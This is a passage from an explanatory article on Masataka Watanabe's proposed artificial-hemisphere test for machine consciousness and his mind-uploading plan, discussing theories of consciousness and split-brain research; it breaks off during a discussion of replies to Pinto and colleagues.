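# Japanese research on artificial brain hemispheres, machine consciousness and mind uploading

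## The proposal and the neuroscience needed to follow it

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, proposes testing whether a machine is conscious by connecting it to a living brain. The machine, an artificial hemisphere, would take over the work of one half of the brain. The person would then judge whether they still see the whole scene in front of them, including the side that only the machine handles. If they do, Watanabe would conclude that the machine is conscious and that its experience has merged with the person's own. He would then use the same connection for mind uploading, moving the person's memories into the machine so that their mind could carry on there after the brain dies. Nobody has yet connected an artificial hemisphere to a brain.

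Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, a general-audience article on the plan, describes the work as theoretical so far. The article is favorable to Watanabe (his laboratory's older University of Tokyo home page lists it as a commercial article), which makes this description somewhat more credible. The University of Tokyo's *研究業績* ("research achievements"), which lists the laboratory's books and papers up to 2026, has no title that reports such a connection.

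### How the proposal developed

Watanabe received his doctorate in engineering at Tokyo in 1998. He also spent time at the California Institute of Technology and the Max Planck Institute in Germany, according to a short biography from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. Much of his experimental work concerns vision. In 2011, he and his colleagues reported in *Science* that activity in the human primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes visual input, varies with what a person attends to and not with what the person is aware of seeing.

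Watanabe proposed the test before he proposed uploading. He presented it at a consciousness conference held in Tucson, Arizona, on 21–26 April 2014. OIST's *Methods and Assumptions for Uploading Consciousness in 20 Years* (2020), the abstract of a later lecture in Okinawa, cites that talk for the idea. He spoke about the test again at Berkeley on 30 April 2014. The abstract for the Berkeley talk, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014), describes putting a candidate mechanism of visual experience into an artificial hemisphere and checking whether anything appears in the part of the visual field that the device serves. It also sketches a smaller version for laboratory animals, in which an artificial link between two living hemispheres could filter out part of the signal. His candidate at the time was a kind of chaotic fluctuation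 in neural activity. By 2019 he favoured a generative model, which runs an internal simulation of the world and corrects it against sensory input. The design of the test stayed much the same because it does not depend on which mechanism is tested.

Watanabe set out both the test and the uploading in a 2017 Japanese book whose title translates as *Brain Consciousness, Machine Consciousness*. On 28 December 2018, he and Tsubasa Nakamura, who had managed projects at Toyota, founded a startup to pursue the book's idea, with Watanabe as technical adviser. In a press release the following March, the company, MinD in a Device (2019), set a goal of uploading a human consciousness within 20 years. In *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness*, an extended English version of the book published in May 2022, Watanabe (2022) proposed that consciousness arises from a neural algorithm. The subtitle of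 Watanabe's *意識の脳科学* (2024) ("The brain science of consciousness") is about opening the door to digital immortality.

Since 2024 Watanabe has also led one of four groups in a state-funded ethics project. According to Ota (2024), in *Dystopia Ethics*, Watanabe's group is to work out what uploading would mean for the identity and continuity of the self. His present laboratory is in the University of Tokyo's engineering faculty. Its research programme, described in the university's *Unraveling the Neural Mechanism of Consciousness via Development of Machine Consciousness*, consists of a large simulated brain network, the hemisphere test, and a device to join the two. The day-to-day work is more modest. According to the laboratory's news page, the University of Tokyo's *ニュース*, its members presented a model of part of the fruit fly's visual system in 2025, and one student has been giving philosophy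 talks on survival and the fear of death.

### Subjective experience and the hard problem

Watanabe uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, or what seeing or hearing is like for the one who sees or hears. In an interview for the official website of the *Dragon Ball* manga, he told Tada (2022) that a brain and a digital camera can both detect a face and focus on it, but that in the brain this comes with an experience of seeing.

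He illustrated the point with binocular rivalry. If one eye is shown vertical stripes and the other horizontal stripes, the viewer sees first one pattern and then the other, switching every few seconds although neither image changes. Nikos Logothetis, whom Watanabe calls his scientific mentor, recorded from the brains of monkeys while they reported which image they saw, and found that the visual cortex also processes the image the animal does not currently see. Watanabe concludes that what the brain processes and what the person experiences are two different things. The recordings support the slightly narrower conclusion that some visual processing happens without experience of its content. Experience could still be identical with some other part of the brain's activity.

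The hard problem is why any of this activity comes with experience. The cognitive scientist Harnad (2012) separates it from the "easy" problem of how organisms do everything they do, which he says science is nowhere near solving either. Feeling is harder to explain because any causal account of what an organism does seems complete without it. For example, a full description of how the brain turns light into the spoken word "red" would include cells, chemicals and muscles, with no obvious need to include the experience of red.

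No theory is generally accepted as having closed this gap. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) writes that researchers cannot currently answer directly whether an AI system is conscious, partly because there is no universally accepted scientific theory. Watanabe responds by looking for a test that researchers could use before they agree on a theory, and that could help them choose one. But the test itself requires an assumption about how the two halves of the brain share the work of seeing.

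### Two hemispheres and what joins them

The cerebrum, the large folded upper part of the brain, has a left and a right hemisphere. The parts of a scene to the left and right of the point a person is looking at are called the visual hemifields. Input from the left hemifield goes mainly to the right hemisphere, and input from the right hemifield goes mainly to the left hemisphere. Each eye sees part of both hemifields and sends input from each to the appropriate hemisphere. People with intact brains don't notice a seam between the hemifields.

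Bundles of nerve fibres called commissures carry signals between the brain's two hemispheres. Watanabe's plan involves the corpus callosum, which is by far the largest, and the anterior and posterior commissures. Each bundle consists of axons, the long, thin extensions through which neurons send signals.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a callosotomy, an operation that cuts the corpus callosum to keep seizures from spreading from one side of the brain to the other. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, an ethics blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, notes that it has been clear since the 1960s that patients can undergo the operation without major complications or changes to their memory and personality. After the more extensive forms of the surgery, though, some patients have a "split brain", in which one hemisphere cannot recognise, or answer questions about, what only the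 other has seen.

Roger Sperry, who shared a Nobel Prize for his research on such patients, believed they had two separate streams of consciousness. Watanabe builds on that reading by assuming that in an intact brain, too, each hemisphere generates the experience of its own hemifield, and that the commissures somehow merge the two. He calls this a "master-master" arrangement, in contrast to one where a single hemisphere generates all the experience and the other only supplies it with data. If the assumption is true, a person who has one hemisphere replaced by a machine should see the machine's hemifield only if the machine generates experience. If the assumption is false, the living hemisphere might generate the experience of both hemifields using the machine's signals, and the test would not show whether the machine generates any. OIST describes the assumption as widely believed, which does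 not mean it is established.

The artificial hemisphere would be a spiking neural network. Its units would send brief all-or-nothing pulses at particular moments, as neurons do, whereas a unit in an ordinary artificial neural network outputs a continuous value that represents how often a neuron fires. MinD in a Device considers these pulses essential for connecting a machine to a brain. The hemisphere would connect to the brain through a brain-machine interface, a device that reads signals from a brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Conventional interfaces often place electrodes in the grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies lie. Watanabe wants to put his electrodes across the cut commissures, where they could in principle reach each of the fibres that the hemispheres use to communicate.

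### Three routes to an uploaded mind

The idea of uploading is older than Watanabe's proposal, and earlier versions of it mostly follow one of two methods.

In one method, technicians would remove the brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices, image the slices with an electron microscope, and use the resulting map of connections to build a working simulation. According to *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, the human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion points of connection, all of which a full emulation would have to map. Its advocates include Hayworth (2010), who called brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death" in *Killed by bad philosophy*.

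Watanabe objects that the scanned copy is not the person who died. The simulation might wake with all the dead person's memories and be certain of being that person, but the original stream of experience would have ended without being carried over. This objection is about identity, so a more accurate scan would not resolve it. It will not persuade someone who thinks a person survives wherever their memories and character do.

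Watanabe's device would take its initial wiring from electron microscope scans of dead brains, as the older method does. Unlike that method, it would use the scans only to create a generic human brain. A particular person's mind would be transferred to it later, over a live connection.

The other established idea is gradual replacement, in which electronic substitutes take the place of a living person's neurons one at a time until the whole cerebrum is synthetic. It resembles the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, with no single moment at which the original stops existing. The idea is well known in philosophy as a thought experiment. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses variations on it to criticise supporters of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, who hold that a human-level AI on conventional computer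 hardware could not be conscious. Gradual replacement has little support as a practical plan. The Oxford Uehiro Centre calls the replacement of individual neurons a remote prospect, and ASCII.jp's *死後も「自分」でいられるか？* ("Can you still be yourself after death?"), a survey of six schemes for preserving a mind, reports that most of them, including some funded by the US government, have no clear path to realisation.

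Watanabe's proposal keeps the continuity of gradual replacement but works with two hemispheres instead of billions of single cells. He models it on callosotomy, in which a surgeon separates the hemispheres. On his account, one stream of consciousness then becomes two, both continue from the original, and nobody dies. He wants to connect each separated hemisphere to an artificial one, let experience spread into it, and only then give up the biological hemisphere. He compares this last stage to a stroke that destroys one hemisphere while the patient lives on with the other.

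The Oxford Uehiro Centre finds that Watanabe's proposal offers continuity of consciousness, which a brain scan does not, and looks much more feasible than replacing neurons one at a time. This comparison sets aside the technical difficulties, which are large. Watanabe would avoid billions of tiny operations, but he would still need an artificial hemisphere that works like a real one and an interface that carries enough of the signals between hemispheres for experience to merge. Dividing one stream of consciousness into two also raises the question of which successor, if any, is the original person.

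### The procedure in outline

Put together from Watanabe's various descriptions, the whole plan has six steps.

1. Engineers build a spiking neural network with the wiring of a human brain, which they recover from electron-microscope scans of dead tissue. They train it on a lifetime's worth of video and give it a virtual body if it turns out to need one. Watanabe expects the result to have a "neutral" consciousness, meaning experience without any particular person's memories.
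2. Surgeons cut the commissures of a living person and insert a thin, two-sided sheet of electrodes. The cut axons regrow onto a coating of biological tissue and attach themselves to the sheet.
3. The sheet links the living left hemisphere to an artificial right hemisphere, and the living right hemisphere to an artificial left one.
4. The person judges whether the left and right halves of the visual field appear as a single experience. This is the subjective test.
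5. The person recalls memories, some of them naturally and others because small electric currents prompt the recall. The artificial hemisphere is supposed to recall the same things at the same time and to store them for itself.
6. The living hemispheres eventually die. If the earlier steps have worked, consciousness continues in the two artificial hemispheres, which engineers later join to each other.

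Watanabe expects step 1 to be the hardest. He told Research Features that the hardware might be ready in about a decade if the interface develops well, but that the real challenge is tuning the simulated network until its activity, including its noise, behaves like that of a mammal's brain.

His descriptions of step 3 do not quite match. When he presents the test by itself, he describes replacing one hemisphere with a machine, which leaves one living and one artificial hemisphere. When he presents uploading, both living hemispheres stay in place, each with an artificial partner. His group's entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of state research grants, describes a single pair, in which one consciousness spans a living and an artificial hemisphere and then passes to one hemisphere alone. The test needs only one such pair, but uploading both of a person's hemispheres needs two, so there would be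 two separate streams of consciousness, each part biological and part machine, for as long as the living brain lasts.

Watanabe told Tada that the experiments would have to start with laboratory animals and that he eventually intends to try the procedure on himself.

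## Natural laws of consciousness and the case for building a conscious machine

Watanabe's plan starts with a conscious network, which engineers could not build on purpose without some idea of what makes a network conscious. He wants researchers to propose a rule that links some brain process to experience, test it, and accept it as a natural law if it keeps passing. He doesn't expect to derive such a rule from known physics or biology. He argues for building a machine by asking where researchers could test one.

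### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Every scientific theory rests in the end on natural laws, which scientists accept because experiments support them, without having an explanation of why they hold.
2. A science of consciousness therefore needs such a law too, one that links some aspect of neural activity to subjective experience.
3. Researchers cannot alter living brains freely enough to test candidate laws.
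4. They can alter machines freely, so they should build the candidate laws into machines and check whether experience appears.

Watanabe calls this "analysis by synthesis", meaning that one comes to understand a thing by trying to make it.

In the interview with Research Features, Watanabe's example of a natural law is the constancy of the speed of light. Einstein assumed that light in a vacuum has the same speed for every observer and worked out what followed, without explaining why it should be so. Watanabe credits the astronomer Arthur Eddington with validating both relativity and the law beneath it. During the solar eclipse of 1919, Eddington measured how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight, which is a prediction of Einstein's later theory of general relativity and only an indirect check on the speed of light. Physics depends on indirect checks, and other astronomers could repeat Eddington's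 measurement. A law of consciousness, however, predicts an experience, which only the one who has it can observe directly. Watanabe's subjective test is his attempt to measure that experience.

Watanabe explains why the test matters by comparing it to aircraft development. People could not have developed a flying machine on the airless Moon, he argues, because good and bad wings would both have failed there and the builders would have learned nothing. OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the announcement of his Okinawa lecture, makes the same comparison but uses outer space instead of the Moon. The comparison is fair but limited, because early aircraft builders could try dozens of cheap prototypes, while each of Watanabe's would need a subject with a surgically implanted interface.

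Other researchers have reached the conclusion in step 4 without relying on natural laws. White (2016), in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, argued that research on artificial systems is a necessary complement to research on living ones, partly because scientists are limited in what they can study in living systems. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) treats artificial systems as experimental platforms for testing whether theories of consciousness hold beyond biology.

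A weak form of step 3 is easy to accept, because a drug or an injury changes many things in a brain at once, and nobody can remove one mechanism from a human brain without changing anything else. Whether living brains are *too* inflexible depends on the law, and they may be flexible enough for the candidate law Watanabe proposed earlier.

### Consciousness as chaotic fluctuation

In 2014, Watanabe proposed what he called the chaotic spatiotemporal fluctuation hypothesis. It divides the activity of each neuron into two parts:

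activity = time-averaged activity + fluctuation

The fluctuation, which many analyses of brain data discard as noise, is what remains after subtracting the average. The averages of all the neurons form a list of numbers called a population vector. According to Watanabe, this list is the content of consciousness, such as the particular pattern a person sees, and the fluctuation is consciousness itself.

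He then needed to explain how the content gets into the consciousness. When the scene changes, the averages of some neurons change. Each local change disturbs the fluctuation, and the disturbance travels through the whole system as a wave. Watanabe assumes that the fluctuation is chaotic in the mathematical sense, which means that it follows fixed rules but is extremely sensitive to its starting state. If two starting states differ by a small amount d, the difference after a time t is roughly

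d × e^(λt)

where λ is a positive number, until the difference is about as large as the system allows. If the difference doubled every 10 milliseconds, for example, one part in a million would grow to the full size of the fluctuation in about 200 milliseconds. Every local difference would soon make a difference everywhere, and Watanabe takes this as the basis for the wholeness of experience.

The same sensitivity makes the fluctuation impossible to decode. To trace the wave back to the change that caused it, an observer would need to know the initial state of every neuron with infinite precision. Watanabe concludes that what the two hemispheres exchange this way is not information in the normal sense, and he accepts that the hypothesis therefore conflicts with known physics.

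As evidence, he offered recordings from electrodes and brain scanners, which he thought supported the existence of large-scale fluctuations with causal effects. Such recordings could show that the fluctuations exist and travel, but not that they are experience, since many other things also happen in the brains of conscious animals.

The animal experiment he sketched in the same talk would go further. An animal whose hemispheres were joined by an artificial link would have to match something in the left half of its visual field with something in the right. If it succeeded with the full link and failed when the link filtered out the fluctuation, Watanabe would count this as strong support. The result would certainly show that the task depends on the fluctuation, but a sceptic could reply that the exact timing of neural pulses carries ordinary signals, which the filter had removed. The experiment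 would use two living hemispheres and no conscious machine, so on Watanabe's account at least one candidate law is open to some testing in living brains.

### Consciousness as a generative model

Watanabe's later candidate, the generative model, is about computation. His company, MinD in a Device, traces the idea to work in the early 1990s by the mathematician David Mumford and by Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues, who were trying to explain the two-way connections between areas of the visual cortex. Signals going up from the senses suggest what might be out there. Signals coming down simulate it, and the simulation brings in what the brain already knows about such things. (Watanabe's sense of "generative model" is narrower than the current one, which covers almost any AI system that produces text or images.)

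A minimal version needs four steps, which repeat many times a second. Let z be the state of the internal simulation and s the sensory input.

1. Advance the simulation by one moment: z′ = F(z), where F holds what the system has learned about how the world changes.
2. Predict the input: p = G(z′), where G turns a state of the simulated world into what the senses should receive from it.
3. Find the error: e = s − p.
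4. Correct the simulation: new z = z′ + k × e, where k sets how much weight the error gets.

Suppose the system is tracking a ball that it expects to move two degrees to the right at each step, and the simulation has the ball at 10 degrees. The simulation moves the ball to 12 and predicts that the eyes will detect it there. They detect it at 13, so the error is 1. With k at 0.5, the simulation corrects the position to 12.5 and continues from there. Over time, the system can also learn by using its errors to improve F and G.

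This is the waking state. Dreaming corresponds to setting k to zero. The senses then no longer correct the simulation, so the simulated ball goes to 12, 14 and 16 degrees whatever is in front of the closed eyes. A richer simulation would drift into scenes with no counterpart in the room. On Watanabe's hypothesis, the experience comes from the simulation in both states, and the only difference is that sensory input keeps the waking simulation matched to the world. This is an attractive feature of the hypothesis, because a theory that tied visual experience to the processing of light from the eyes would need a separate account of why people see things in dreams.

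The proposed law is too easy to satisfy. Engineers use loops of this form to track aircraft by radar, and few people would say that a radar tracker has experiences. A usable law would have to state how rich the simulation must be, or what else the system needs. MinD in a Device gave no such threshold in 2019, when it announced that a machine with a generative model could be conscious and that the company's first products would use generative models to help doctors read medical images. Taken at face value, the first claim raises the question of whether the diagnostic software would also be conscious.

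The University of Tokyo describes the hypothesis as a working one that would determine the network's architecture and its loss function, the quantity that training reduces. In the loop above, an obvious loss would be the average of e². The researchers would then check the trained network from outside, for example by testing whether it recognises objects and whether its activity resembles the noisy activity of mammalian brains. These checks can show that the engineers built what they intended, but the laboratory's research programme relies on the subjective test to determine whether the network is conscious.

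### Does accepting a law remove the hard problem?

Watanabe told Research Features that once we acknowledge the need for such a law, the hard problem and the explanatory gap "vanish into thin air". In *Creating Conscious Machines*, a paper for a Japanese philosophy of science journal, he makes the more cautious claim that natural laws can bridge the gap (Watanabe, 2024), which implies that the gap still exists.

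The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the hard problem in the 1990s, agrees with much of Watanabe's argument. He also thinks that science should add basic "psychophysical laws" connecting physical processes with experience, and that we should not expect to derive them from physics. One of his tentative suggestions is that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. But he does not think this dissolves the problem. He grants that a theory with such laws would not explain why experience exists at all, just as physics does not explain why matter exists.

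Chalmers's description seems more accurate. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, distinguishes two components of a good explanation. It identifies what makes a difference to a phenomenon and what the phenomenon makes a difference to, and it typically produces understanding in the person who receives it. A well-tested law could provide much of the first component by specifying that experience appears when a generative model runs and disappears when it stops. But someone who wonders why a generative model should feel like anything would be as puzzled as before. Watanabe could reply that people who ask why the speed of light is constant are in the same position, and that physics does well without satisfying them.

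Physicists who dropped the constancy of the speed of light would get measurable quantities wrong, but neuroscientists might drop a law of consciousness without losing any predictions about what people do or say, since, as Harnad noted, causal accounts seem complete without experience. The 2014 hypothesis partly avoids this problem because it predicts that an animal will fail a task, but it can do so only because Watanabe was willing to let it conflict with known physics.

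Another possibility is that no basic law is needed. In *New Biological Naturalism on Consciousness*, a survey in Japanese, Ogusa and Niikawa (2024) compare two theories that try to do without one. On their reading, Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt hold that the gap between brains and experience is in our knowledge and not in nature. They think consciousness is just certain complex processes in nervous systems, much as the fluidity of water is just its molecules and how they interact. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka want to study consciousness the way biologists came to study life. Biologists still disagree about what life is, but they broadly agree on a list of features, such as metabolism and reproduction, that are jointly enough for it, and that list let them study life without mysterious extra ingredients. If either approach worked, Watanabe's step 2 would be false, because the link between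 brains and experience would not be a basic law of nature.

### Choosing between two laws

The fluctuation hypothesis and the generative model hypothesis can both explain why a healthy person who is awake reports seeing things, because on Watanabe's assumptions both processes occur in that person's brain. More reports from healthy people will therefore not settle which hypothesis is right. Researchers need a case where one process occurs without the other, such as a network that runs a generative model with no chaotic fluctuation. This network would have some experience under the generative model hypothesis but none under the fluctuation hypothesis.

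Building the network and asking whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because a network trained to describe its visual input would do so with or without consciousness. Watanabe told Tada that no external observation can test for consciousness, because a "philosophical zombie", a hypothetical being with no consciousness, would look and behave exactly like a person.

The researchers also cannot just add up the evidence, because what counts as evidence depends on the theory. For this reason, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which tries to estimate how likely it is that AI systems are conscious, uses 13 stances on consciousness. Being made of biological neurons, for example, is strong evidence of consciousness according to some theories and largely incidental according to others. The project can track how the evidence looks from each stance as AI systems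 change, but it urges particular caution about the resulting probabilities. This tracking is useful to people who have to act under uncertainty, but it does not show which stance is right.

If the subjective test works as Watanabe intends, it would provide the missing observation, but building a single device that passes would not be enough. The device he describes would combine the wiring of a human brain, the training of a generative model and the complex noise of mammalian neural activity. If a person connected to it saw the machine's hemifield, any of these or some combination might be responsible. To tell them apart, engineers would have to build further devices that each leave something out, and volunteers would have to try them. In principle, this is easier with machines than with brains, because builders can remove one ingredient at a time. These extra tests make the programme much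 longer than a single experiment, and Watanabe says little about this stage in his published outlines.

### Whether the law could hold for a machine

All of this assumes that a machine can be conscious. Watanabe thinks it can because, in his view, the brain is nothing more than an electrical circuit. He told Tada that most scientists therefore expect a machine to be conscious if it reproduces the circuit's characteristics well enough.

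The neuroscientist Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, thinks this expectation may be wrong. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that people too easily accept computational functionalism, the widely held view that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness. A digital computer applies a finite set of rules to symbols, and for this kind of computation only the order of the steps matters, not the time between them. Brains also depend on precise timing, electrical fields, chemicals that diffuse freely between cells, and metabolism. A computer can simulate many of these processes, but a simulated metabolism does not keep anything alive. Seth's alternative is biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for a general audience, Seth (2026)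 argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

Seth's objection affects Watanabe's two candidates differently. The generative model is an algorithm, so if Seth is right, running it on a computer might produce a good simulation of seeing with no experience at all. The fluctuation hypothesis is about physical dynamics, which is closer to Seth's way of thinking, but he lists deterministic chaos among the processes that digital computers can only approximate. A computer stores each number to a limited precision, so smaller differences are lost. If consciousness requires *every* local difference to affect the whole, a simulated spiking network does not quite meet that requirement. A close approximation might be enough, but the hypothesis as Watanabe stated it does not specify how close.

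Seth thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely along current lines of AI development but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. He does not claim to have shown that a conscious machine is impossible. A spiking network with human wiring is more like a brain than a chatbot is. Building it from physical circuits that behave like neurons, instead of simulating it on an ordinary computer, would answer some of his concerns about timing but would not give the network a metabolism.

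If Seth is right, a negative result from analysis by synthesis would be hard to interpret. Ginsburg and Jablonka, for example, list eight features that they claim are together sufficient for consciousness, including selective attention, integration over time and the ability to tell oneself from others. But as Ogusa and Niikawa explain, they make this claim only for living systems, so a robot that had all eight features and no consciousness would not refute them. Similarly, if Watanabe's device produced no experience, the law built into it might be false, or it might be true of living brains but not of machines, and the experiment could not show which. A positive result would be much more informative because, if the test is valid, experience in a machine that is not alive would refute biological naturalism.

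### The dual-laws model

Two other researchers at the University of Tokyo, Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, also want to build conscious systems to understand consciousness. But they write in *Dual-Laws Model for a theory of artificial consciousness* (2026) that objectively verifying the mechanism that generates consciousness is "extremely difficult" because consciousness is subjective. They think that even if someone built a conscious system, its consciousness would probably remain unverifiable.

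They therefore want a theory to do more than propose a mechanism. It should answer seven questions: how experience arises, why the one who experiences is also the one who acts, how consciousness affects the physical world, why there are different levels of consciousness, what consciousness is for, why its contents are so varied, and whether the theory applies to artefacts. They hope that requiring answers to all seven would leave far fewer candidate mechanisms.

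Their own proposal describes a system at two levels. The lower level contains the physical parts, such as neurons and synapses. At the upper level, groups of these parts act as functions, each of which turns an input into an output. The system combines functions in a particular order to form an equation, and it measures how far it is from satisfying that equation. For example, the equation might require that function B undo function A, so that for any input u

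error = B(A(u)) − u

The system can reduce this error in two ways. It can adjust the physical parts until B undoes A, which Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call Type 1 control. Or it can set itself a different equation by choosing different functions or a different order, which they call Type 2 control. The upper level has its own rules for making that choice, hence "dual laws". Ohmura and Kuniyoshi identify these rules with the self. They regard Type 1 control as necessary for consciousness, which stops when that control stops, so consciousness is all-or-nothing in their model.

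The loop in Watanabe's generative model also reduces an error, but that error is always the difference between the input and the prediction. In the dual-laws model, the system can change the equation it uses to calculate the error. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi hypothesize that a system with only one level of dynamics cannot account for consciousness, and the minimal loop above appears to be such a system. A more elaborate generative model that chose its own goals might meet their requirement.

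They expect a conscious machine to have two unusual features. It would form its own goals, and it could ignore its surroundings, as a person does when too absorbed to hear someone speak. Neither feature would settle whether a machine is conscious, because on their account a machine could be conscious without either. They report that the model yields coherent answers to all seven questions, though they wrote the questions themselves. They acknowledge that the discussion is speculative until someone builds a working system based on the model.

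Ohmura and Kuniyoshi agree with Watanabe that researchers will have to build conscious machines, and for a similar reason. The upper level of their model consists of functions, and nobody can directly observe how these change over time in a living brain. But they disagree with him about what would count as success. They think their model becomes more credible if it helps engineers build systems whose mental operations need consciousness, but an unconscious machine might be just as useful and its theory just as coherent. Watanabe's test is meant to detect such a machine, and whether it can depends on what each half of a human brain experiences.

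## Whether a divided brain has two streams of consciousness

Watanabe's proposal depends on two claims about human brains. They are easy to confuse because much of the evidence for both comes from the same few patients.

- Independence: one hemisphere can generate experience without any signals from the other.
- Joining: in an intact brain, each hemisphere generates the experience of its own hemifield, and the commissures combine the two experiences into one.

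If the independence claim were false, there would be little reason to expect half a brain, living or artificial, to be conscious. An artificial hemisphere might be conscious but never share its experience with the person connected to it if the joining claim were false. The joining claim includes the master-master assumption and adds that the commissures do the combining.

Someone can accept independence but reject joining. Similarly, the fact that either pilot can land an airliner alone doesn't mean that both are flying it when they sit side by side.

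Counting streams also requires defining what a stream is. In *Split-Brain*, a review of the field, De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) ask whether all the experiences a brain generates belong to one subject. If they do, the brain has a single first-person perspective, and therefore one stream, even if its parts share information poorly. If each hemisphere has its own perspective, there are two streams.

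### One hemisphere on its own

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing a diseased hemisphere, and the patients are still conscious afterwards. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, cite these cases, brain injuries and the Wada test as evidence that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. In the Wada test, doctors briefly anaesthetise one hemisphere, usually to find out which side controls speech. The remaining hemisphere has years to take over functions after a removal, but the Wada test is over in minutes, so reorganisation cannot explain its results. However, a patient whose speaking hemisphere is anaesthetised cannot describe any experience at the time.

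In all these cases the working hemisphere keeps its connections to the senses and to the brainstem and thalamus, deep structures that help keep the cortex awake. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons leave the diseased hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply but disconnect it from the other hemisphere and from the structures beneath it. Nobody can question such a hemisphere, because it has also lost its connections to the muscles.

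Colombo and colleagues looked for signs of consciousness in its electrical activity. They used scalp recordings of ten awake children, made before the operation and between 7 months and almost 3 years after it. Seven of the children had had a whole hemisphere disconnected and three a large part of one. The researchers measured how quickly the power of the signal falls as its frequency rises. Over the range they studied, this is roughly

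power = c × f^β

where f is the frequency, c is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is a negative number. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if β is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates, as it does in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Although the children were awake, the typical value was between those for the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep in recordings from 44 healthy children. The other side of the brain stayed close to the waking range. Activity in the disconnected cortex also differed from ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were weaker and longer, and it had no spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

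Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is reduced or absent. Slow waves are good evidence for this but not proof, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Two earlier brain-imaging studies found that networks inside disconnected hemispheres were largely preserved, and one of the teams suggested that such a hemisphere might be an "island of awareness" with something like dreams. But similar networks also persist under anaesthesia.

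The findings are partly encouraging for Watanabe. The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other one, but its activity did not slow significantly, so cutting the commissures probably does not put cortex into this state. A sleep study of callosotomy patients, *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation of Sleep Slow Waves*, supports this. Slow waves crossed less often between the separated hemispheres, but the patients did not begin to sleep with one hemisphere at a time. Both living hemispheres in Watanabe's procedure should therefore stay awake after the cut.

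There is good evidence that a hemisphere can be conscious independently if it keeps its connections other than the commissures, but this is doubtful if it has lost them all. That may be a problem for an artificial hemisphere connected to the brain only through the commissures, because it would receive nothing from the brainstem or thalamus. If living cortex needs that input to be conscious, engineers might have to build a substitute for it.

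### What Sperry and Gazzaniga found

None of these patients had two working hemispheres that were awake and separated from each other. In the 1960s, at the California Institute of Technology, Roger Sperry and his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga studied people who did.

Their method relied on the brain's crossed wiring. The patient looks at a central point while the experimenter flashes a word or picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. Only the opposite hemisphere receives it directly. The patient then replies by speaking, which the left hemisphere controls in most people, or with one hand, which the hemisphere on the opposite side mainly controls. By varying the side of the flash and the kind of reply, the experimenter can see what information passes between the hemispheres. Touch can be tested in a similar way, by placing an object in one hand, out of the patient's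 sight.

When the picture was on the right, patients named it or pointed to it with the right hand. When it was on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the correct object from a group with the left hand. De Haan and colleagues describe a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not say why.

In another experiment with Joe, researchers flashed a digit on his left and had him guess it aloud. After each guess, his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number, until he said the right one. This looks like one person helping another, but de Haan and colleagues point out that a single person who knew the digit but had trouble saying it might also have used the pointing to find the word.

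In his Nobel lecture, *Some Effects of Disconnecting the Cerebral Hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) described each separated hemisphere as having its own largely private perceptions and memories.

The patients gave a different impression in daily life from the start. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) note that they maintain social relationships and many hold a job. The patients generally report feeling unchanged. De Haan and colleagues think a second conscious subject, even one that could not speak, would probably have made itself known.

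Neither observation is strong evidence against two streams. When patients say they feel unchanged, the statement comes from the speaking hemisphere, which has no way to report what the other experiences. Two subjects with the same body, the same past and nearly the same view of the world (because the eyes move freely) would also seldom have reason to disagree.

### Patients who can answer with either hand

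Pinto and colleagues (2017) posed a more serious challenge with the laboratory experiments in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They tested two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. They ran many trials, tracked the patients' eyes, and systematically varied whether the patient answered in speech, with the left hand or with the right.

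Neither patient could reliably compare a picture on the left with one on the right, which agrees with the older studies. But both could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and their reports of its location, orientation and identity were well above chance. How they replied made no difference, even when they were highly confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides visual perception without creating two perceivers. De Haan and colleagues compare this possibility to one person watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

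Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, a reply whose authors include Gazzaniga, offered three other explanations:

- Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, so the hemisphere that saw the picture might have directed either hand.
- Crude information about location might cross through structures below the cortex, which the surgery leaves intact.
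- One hemisphere might pass information to the other by cross-cueing, which means making a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other hemisphere can detect.

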